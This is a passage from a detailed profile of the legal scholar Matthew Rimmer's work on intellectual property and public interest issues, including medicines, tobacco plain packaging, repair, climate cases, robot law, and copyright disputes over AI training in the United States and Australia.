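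It also discusses Pogge's own proposal, the Health Impact Fund. A company would register a new medicine with the fund and sell it everywhere at about the cost of making it. For ten years, the fund would pay the company according to how much the medicine improved people's health. A malaria drug could therefore earn more than a cure for baldness, even if malaria patients had almost no money. But the fund would need billions of dollars a year from governments, and someone would have to compare the benefits of very different drugs. No group of governments has yet paid for such a fund. Rimmer nevertheless thought Pogge's plan for a similar fund for green inventions deserved further consideration.

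In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend the TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for products needed to fight COVID-19. Rimmer supported the waiver and argued for wider access in an article, *The People's Vaccine* (2022).

The drug industry replied that patents were not holding up supply. It said vaccine makers needed scarce ingredients and skilled staff, and a waiver would not make anyone share manufacturing know-how. This argument has considerable merit, especially for the new mRNA vaccines. But some manufacturers in developing countries said they could produce vaccines if they had the rights and the technology, and removing the legal barrier only once they were ready would have caused further delay.

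In June 2022 the organisation's members settled on a much narrower measure than a full waiver. For five years, developing countries could use simpler compulsory licences for COVID-19 vaccines and export more of what they made. The decision did not cover tests and treatments, and members could not agree to add them later. By early 2024 no country had used it. Vaccines were plentiful by the time it passed, so its lack of use is weak evidence of what a full waiver in 2020 would have done.

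### Tobacco

Rimmer's tobacco work has had the clearest success. In *The case for the plain packaging of tobacco products* (2008), Rimmer and the public health researchers Becky Freeman and Simon Chapman argued that the packet had become the industry's main way to promote cigarettes once governments banned other advertising. They reviewed the industry's internal statements about packets as advertising and studies of how plain packets might affect smokers, and they answered the legal objections. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Industry Arguments Against Plain Packaging*, British American Tobacco made those objections to the British government that same year, claiming that TRIPS and human rights law limited the power to introduce plain packaging.

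Australia became the first country to require plain packs, in December 2012. Cigarettes now come in drab brown packets with large health warnings and the brand name in a standard typeface. Opponents challenged the law in three places:

- **The High Court of Australia.** Tobacco companies argued that the government had taken their trade marks without the fair compensation the Constitution requires. In 2012 they lost by six votes to one. The judges accepted that the law restricted the companies' property, but held that the government had not acquired any.
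- **An investment tribunal.** Philip Morris Asia, based in Hong Kong, brought a claim under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed it in December 2015 because the company had bought the Australian business when it could already foresee the dispute. The panel never ruled on plain packaging itself.
- **The World Trade Organization.** Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia argued that the law breached TRIPS and other trade rules. A panel rejected their claims in 2018, and the first two countries lost an appeal in 2020.

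The trade ruling depended partly on a point Rimmer had explained in his 2004 manual on plants. A trade mark, like a plant breeder's right, lets its owner exclude others but does not give the owner a right to use it. Governments may therefore restrict the use of a trade mark if they have a good enough reason.

The investment claim is better evidence for his worries about trade agreements than for his views on tobacco. Australia won on a technicality after four years and recovered roughly half of the $24 million or so it spent on the case. A 2016 government review attributed about a quarter of the fall in smoking over the previous three years to the new packaging. Tobacco taxes also rose steeply in that period, so the effects are hard to separate.

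Rimmer has since moved from packaging to supporting an end to tobacco sales. The British bill he endorsed in 2025 bans sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, so the minimum age rises by a year every year and current adult smokers can still buy tobacco. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before the sales ban took effect. Critics usually object that smokers will buy illegal cigarettes instead. Australia already has a large black market, so illegal sales look like a more serious obstacle to the policy there than trade mark law.

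### Repair, green claims and the courts

Rimmer, Bita Amani and Caroline Ncube edited a 2024 collection that brings together some of these subjects. It covers intellectual property and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and climate. The right to repair fits the goal on responsible consumption, because people throw away fewer machines if they can mend them.

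Patents can restrict repair, because replacing enough of a patented product may amount to making a new one. In *Calidad v Seiko Epson* (2020), the High Court of Australia considered used printer cartridges that another company had modified and refilled. It held by four votes to three that Seiko's patent rights over each cartridge ended when it was first sold, and that the changes had not produced a new cartridge. Rimmer discussed the consequences in *The Right to Repair* (2023), an article on patent law and 3D printing. The ruling helps people who refurbish a product they have bought, but printing a patented spare part from scratch still counts as making a new one.

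Greenwashing means making a product or policy sound better for the environment than it is. In 2012, Rimmer was working on a book about green branding and trade marks. He later applied the term "greenwashing" to the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), whose environment chapter does not contain the words "climate change".

Rimmer's recent comments on climate litigation concern *Pabai Pabai v Commonwealth*. Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai, from islands between Australia and Papua New Guinea, argued that the Australian government had a duty of care to protect Torres Strait Islanders from climate change. The Federal Court ruled against them on 15 July 2025, according to the environmental legal centre EDO (2025). Justice Michael Wigney accepted that climate change was ravaging the islands. But he held that the law did not currently support the claim, according to the law firm Phi Finney McDonald.

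Rimmer's comments appeared on Infojustice the next day. He credited the judge with "a significant amount of judicial humility" for leaving any change in the law to higher courts or Parliament. He also thought the loss of Ailan Kastom (the islanders' customs and traditions) and the protection of their traditional knowledge deserved more attention. He contrasted the ruling with two others. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the rights of another group of Torres Strait Islanders by failing to protect them adequately.

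Neither comparison would help an appeal much. The Dutch court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, and Australia has no national equivalent. The committee's findings do not bind Australian courts, and the islanders in *Pabai* had sued for negligence. Rimmer's later conference paper on the case covers the prospects of an appeal, as well as human rights and native title claims, which may be more promising.

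## How did he come to write on robots and AI, and what has he said?

Rimmer seems to have taken up robots after he moved to QUT in 2015. The university holds a robotics festival, Robotronica, every two years, and that year's program raised questions about copyright. A robot named Shimon improvised music, Jason Barnes drummed at great speed with a prosthetic arm, and in the finale a robot mimicked a trapeze artist. Barnes's drumming is the easier case for copyright law because a person was playing. Shimon's music is harder because its author could be the programmer, the musicians Shimon learned from, or nobody.

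On 7 October 2016 QUT held a symposium called Regulating Robots for people from law, philosophy, public policy and robotics. Topics included police drones and privacy, farm robots, and machines that do lawyers' work. In the university's announcement, carried in Nanowerk's *Robot law* (2016), Rimmer said that robots were automating everyday life and that "the legal system is not prepared to cope with the complex issues". He hoped the event would help establish robot law, the study of how law should treat robots and automated systems, as a discipline. QUT billed it as the first multi-disciplinary symposium of its kind, but scholars in North America had held regular "We Robot" conferences since 2012.

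### The Wild West essay

*The Wild West of Robot Law* (Rimmer, 2017), a short article for the magazine *Australasian Science*, takes its theme from *Westworld*, a television series about a theme park populated by androids. Most of the article summarizes other people's proposals, and Rimmer's own argument takes up only a few sentences. He thought robotics was still a frontier, governed as much by social norms and the market as by legal rules. He wanted standards for robots in surgery, patient care and prosthetics, because medicine already had a history of disputes over liability. He welcomed the attempts to write new rules as a way to "civilize" the frontier.

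The most detailed proposals came from the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which approved a report on robots in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2. The committee wanted the European Union (EU) to define "smart robots", register them, and study who should pay when one causes harm. It was also interested in insurance. Suppose a driverless car that has learned from experience hits a cyclist, and nobody can show that the maker, programmer or owner was careless. The cyclist would still get compensation if every such car had to carry insurance.

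The committee also drafted a code of ethics for engineers and two "licences", one for designers and one for users. The licences were lists of principles, for example that users should not turn a robot into a weapon. Rimmer called them licensing schemes, which is misleading because nobody would have had to apply for a permit. He also left out the most controversial idea in the report, that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against this idea in 2018.

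His account stopped at the committee's vote, so it was slightly out of date when it appeared in the May/June issue. The full Parliament had adopted its resolution on 16 February, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The resolution also proposed an off switch in every robot and a European agency for robotics and AI. At the time, Australia had an inquiry into drones and some trials of driverless cars, but no general review of robot law.

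The resolution was only a request, since the Parliament cannot propose EU laws. The European Commission can, but it never proposed a robot code. The EU instead adopted the AI Act in 2024, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to risk. The Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but not a register of individual robots. A separate 2024 directive classes software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim against its maker without proving carelessness. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. There is still no general insurance scheme for robots.

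Rimmer also reported on the idea of a robot tax. Bill Gates had argued that if a factory worker pays tax on $50,000 of work, a robot that takes over the job should be taxed at a similar level. The money could retrain displaced workers. Critics replied that such a tax would discourage research and investment. Rimmer did not take a side. It is also hard to decide what to tax, because a spreadsheet can replace a clerk just as a mechanical arm can replace a welder. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in the same month it adopted its resolution.

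### Can a machine be an author or an inventor?

Rimmer noted that the High Court of Australia had insisted on human authorship for copyright. He was probably thinking of *IceTV v Nine Network* (2009), a case about television schedules. The Full Federal Court applied the reasoning in that case a year later, when it refused copyright in telephone directories that software had largely compiled. The European committee, by contrast, wanted criteria for protecting works that computers or robots produce. Rimmer described both positions without saying which he preferred.

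The courts have since answered a similar question about patents. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In July 2021 an Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, accepted this. The Patents Act does not define "inventor", and he pointed out that similar words, such as "dishwasher", can mean a person or a machine. Five judges of the Full Federal Court unanimously reversed him in April 2022. They reasoned that the right to a patent starts with the inventor, who must therefore be a person able to hold and pass on rights. The High Court refused to hear an appeal that November.

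The ruling does not stop companies from patenting inventions they make with AI, as long as a human did enough to count as the inventor, though it is still unclear how much is enough.

In the 2017 essay, Rimmer also noted briefly that the makers of *RoboCop* had asserted their trade mark against security firms and that Lucasfilm owned one on the word "Droid". Japanese, Korean and German companies topped the rankings for robotics patents, he wrote, and some developers preferred open licences. Driverless cars raised questions about road rules, drones about aviation law, and underwater robots about the law of the sea. He mentioned the campaign to ban "killer robots" but did not say whether he supported it.

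### Police robots and 3D printers

On 20 August 2017 Rimmer chaired a panel on police robots at Robotronica. According to QUT's *RoboCop*, the speakers were Brad Wright of the Queensland police, the criminologist Monique Mann and James Mullins, an engineer who built robots for police forces. Wright, who had introduced drones to the Queensland force, told QUT (2017) that the first one could fly for only six minutes, whereas ordinary commercial models could now fly for 40 and had thermal cameras. He thought machines that decide for themselves when to use force were still some way off.

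Mann was more worried, and thought police automation had already passed the point where it needed regulation. She wanted rules on robots' use of force and on evidence gathered by "softbots", such as the computer-generated children that police use to catch online predators. QUT's announcement quotes both of them but not Rimmer, so it doesn't show what he thought. In 2025, Australians gained a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but much of what police do to enforce the law is exempt.

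From 2017 Rimmer's main technology project was 3D printing, which raises more familiar problems. For example, someone who scans a sculpture and prints a copy may infringe copyright. The project covered robotics only as one of several industries that printing might affect. Rimmer interviewed people in community workshops and the printing industry, and also looked at product liability and gun control, according to Onalytica's *Interview with Matthew Rimmer* (2021). He edited a collection, *3D Printing and Beyond* (2019), with the law professors Dinusha Mendis and Mark Lemley.

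One question at a QUT copyright symposium on 29 October 2020 was whether copyright law was still fit for purpose given AI, robotics and 3D printing. Rimmer gave three talks there, none of them about AI, according to the program, QUT Faculty of Law's *Copyright Law and the Creative Industries*. One was about museums that print copies of their collections, such as a version of Klimt's *The Kiss* for people with disabilities. The others were about the right to repair and about Adafruit, an American electronics company that publishes its designs.

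Other speakers discussed AI. Bruce Arnold argued that AI, not human authors, would script the richest online games. Michael Guihot discussed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year. He asked whether using texts to train it raised copyright problems and whether anyone would own what it wrote, questions that became widely discussed after ChatGPT came out two years later.

Rimmer's next event with a link to AI was a symposium on 29 November 2024 about a United Nations summit held that September. Governments at the summit had adopted the Pact for the Future and an agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact, which includes plans for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. According to QUT's *The Summit of the Future*, Rimmer spoke at the symposium about intellectual property and the Sustainable Development Goals, while Viviana Muñoz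 Tellez gave the talk on the compact. He had commented on the pact and the compact to QUT (2024) two months earlier, asking Australia to pay for more technology transfer to poorer countries and to make data more open. He did not mention AI in those comments either.

His biographies do not reliably show when he worked on the subject. The note on the 2017 essay does not list robots among his current research. The biographies from 2020 and 2021 list "the regulation of robotics and artificial intelligence", although his talks in 2020 were about other things. Later versions, on The Conversation and Green Agenda, replace it with topics such as greenwashing and repair, while QUT's staff page still has the older list. His most substantial known work on AI came out after the topic had disappeared from the newer profiles.

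### Copyright and AI training

Rimmer (2026) surveyed the copyright disputes over AI in *Night at the Artificial Museum*, a 60-page article with a focus on galleries, libraries, archives and museums. He began with Dataland, a planned museum of AI art in Los Angeles that was to draw on millions of images from institutions such as the Smithsonian. Stuhldreier, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) introduced the article in its journal issue, *Digital Cultural Heritage, AI, and Authenticity*, as a legal overview and a resource for later research. That description is fair, because most of the article reports what judges and litigants have said.

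By November 2025 there were 59 copyright suits against AI developers in American courts. Most turn on fair use, which Rimmer had wanted Australia to adopt. Three early rulings show how unsettled the law is:

- In *Thomson Reuters v Ross* (February 2025), a legal research company had used a rival's case summaries to develop a competing product. The judge rejected its fair use defence, but noted that the product was not generative AI.
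- In *Bartz v Anthropic* (23 June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning books the company had bought. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.
- In *Kadrey v Meta* (25 June 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had made the wrong arguments. He thought such training would usually be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

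Rimmer concluded that higher courts or Congress might have to resolve the conflict. He is right that the two June rulings conflict, and they came from the same federal district within two days of each other. The *Ross* case is less comparable, since it concerned a direct competitor and a different kind of AI. He also named the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit as a court that might settle the matter. That seems to be a mistake, because the Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals, and appeals in the two California cases would go to the Ninth Circuit.

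His firmest judgment concerns museums and libraries. A state library might want to train a program on its photographs to restore damaged ones, but it often owns only the prints and not the copyright. Rimmer doubted that the existing exceptions for cultural institutions would protect such a project, because they are narrow and legislators have not properly updated them even for the digital age. He called the American litigation a "cautionary tale" for the sector.

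The library might not own the results either. Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture that he said his machine had made on its own. An American appeal court ruled against him in March 2025 because the law requires a human author. Rimmer recounted the case at length without criticising the outcome.

He was warier about Indigenous art. He described a "long wretched history" of misappropriation and cited lawyers who fear that anyone can now generate fake "Aboriginal style" pictures. Those lawyers want Indigenous people to have a say in how developers build and use AI. Copyright would give Indigenous people little say, because it does not normally protect artistic styles or a community's traditional knowledge.

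Rimmer did not say whether he thinks AI training should be fair use. He also did not return to his old proposal that Australia adopt the American fair use exception, though AI has made that proposal far more contentious. He does not seem to have written about AI safety in the narrower sense of keeping advanced systems under human control.

### Australia's dispute over AI training

Australia has no general fair use exception, so a company that copies Australian novels onto a server in Sydney to train a model probably needs permission. If it copies them onto a server in California, American law normally applies. This is one reason the copyright dispute has become linked to plans for data centres.

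In 2024 a Senate committee described AI companies' use of creative works as "unprecedented theft". Rimmer objected that Australian courts had not decided the point, and he thought the committee had favoured the creative industries' submissions. His legal objection is sound, particularly for training done overseas, but it does not rebut the committee's case for paying authors.

The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, took a different view in 2025 and raised the idea of an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works to train AI without a licence. In October that year, the government rejected the idea, as National Law Review's *Copyright Act in Australia Won’t Permit Free use of Copyright Works* (2025) reported. Rimmer quoted the Attorney-General's announcement and noted that Japan, Singapore and the EU have such exceptions, but did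 not take a side.

The argument continued after the decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported in July that AI companies, including Anthropic, were offering billions of dollars in data centre investment while seeking an exemption, and that the governing Labor Party was split. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that artists would keep control of their work and called anything less "theft", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, wrongly treated the matter as already legislated.

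In September a leak showed that the government was considering ways to allow training on local content, as Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a group of rights holders, listed three options in a letter of 2 November:

- Under a statutory licence, the law itself would permit training in return for payment, and a novelist could not refuse.
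- Under extended collective licensing, an organisation representing many authors would license their books along with those of authors who never joined it. Such schemes usually let authors opt out.
- Under a quota, a developer would gain protection after making a set number of deals with rights holders.

The coalition argued that any of these would break Australia's treaty obligations and destroy the market for voluntary licences. The News/Media Alliance (2026) had objected in October that the reported plans would let companies take works first and leave owners to opt out. Both letters come from opponents of the plans, so they may describe them less favourably than a supporter would. A supporter could reply that individual deals mostly benefit large publishers, and that a statutory scheme might be the only way a little-known poet gets paid.

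The government had released no draft law by the date of the coalition's letter, and the dispute was still open in mid-November. A former chair of the national competition regulator then urged ministers to reconsider, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). He preferred negotiated licences or a court's intervention, and warned of a constitutional challenge. The challenge would most likely rely on the compensation rule that the tobacco companies used in 2012. Authors might have a better case than those companies did, because a statutory licence would let other firms use their work, whereas plain packaging did not let anyone else use the cigarette brands.

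Rimmer does not appear to have commented on these options. A statutory licence closely resembles the compulsory licences he has supported for patents on medicines and clean technology. But he defended those as a way to get essential goods to people who could not afford them, which does not imply that he wants the same for companies training AI.
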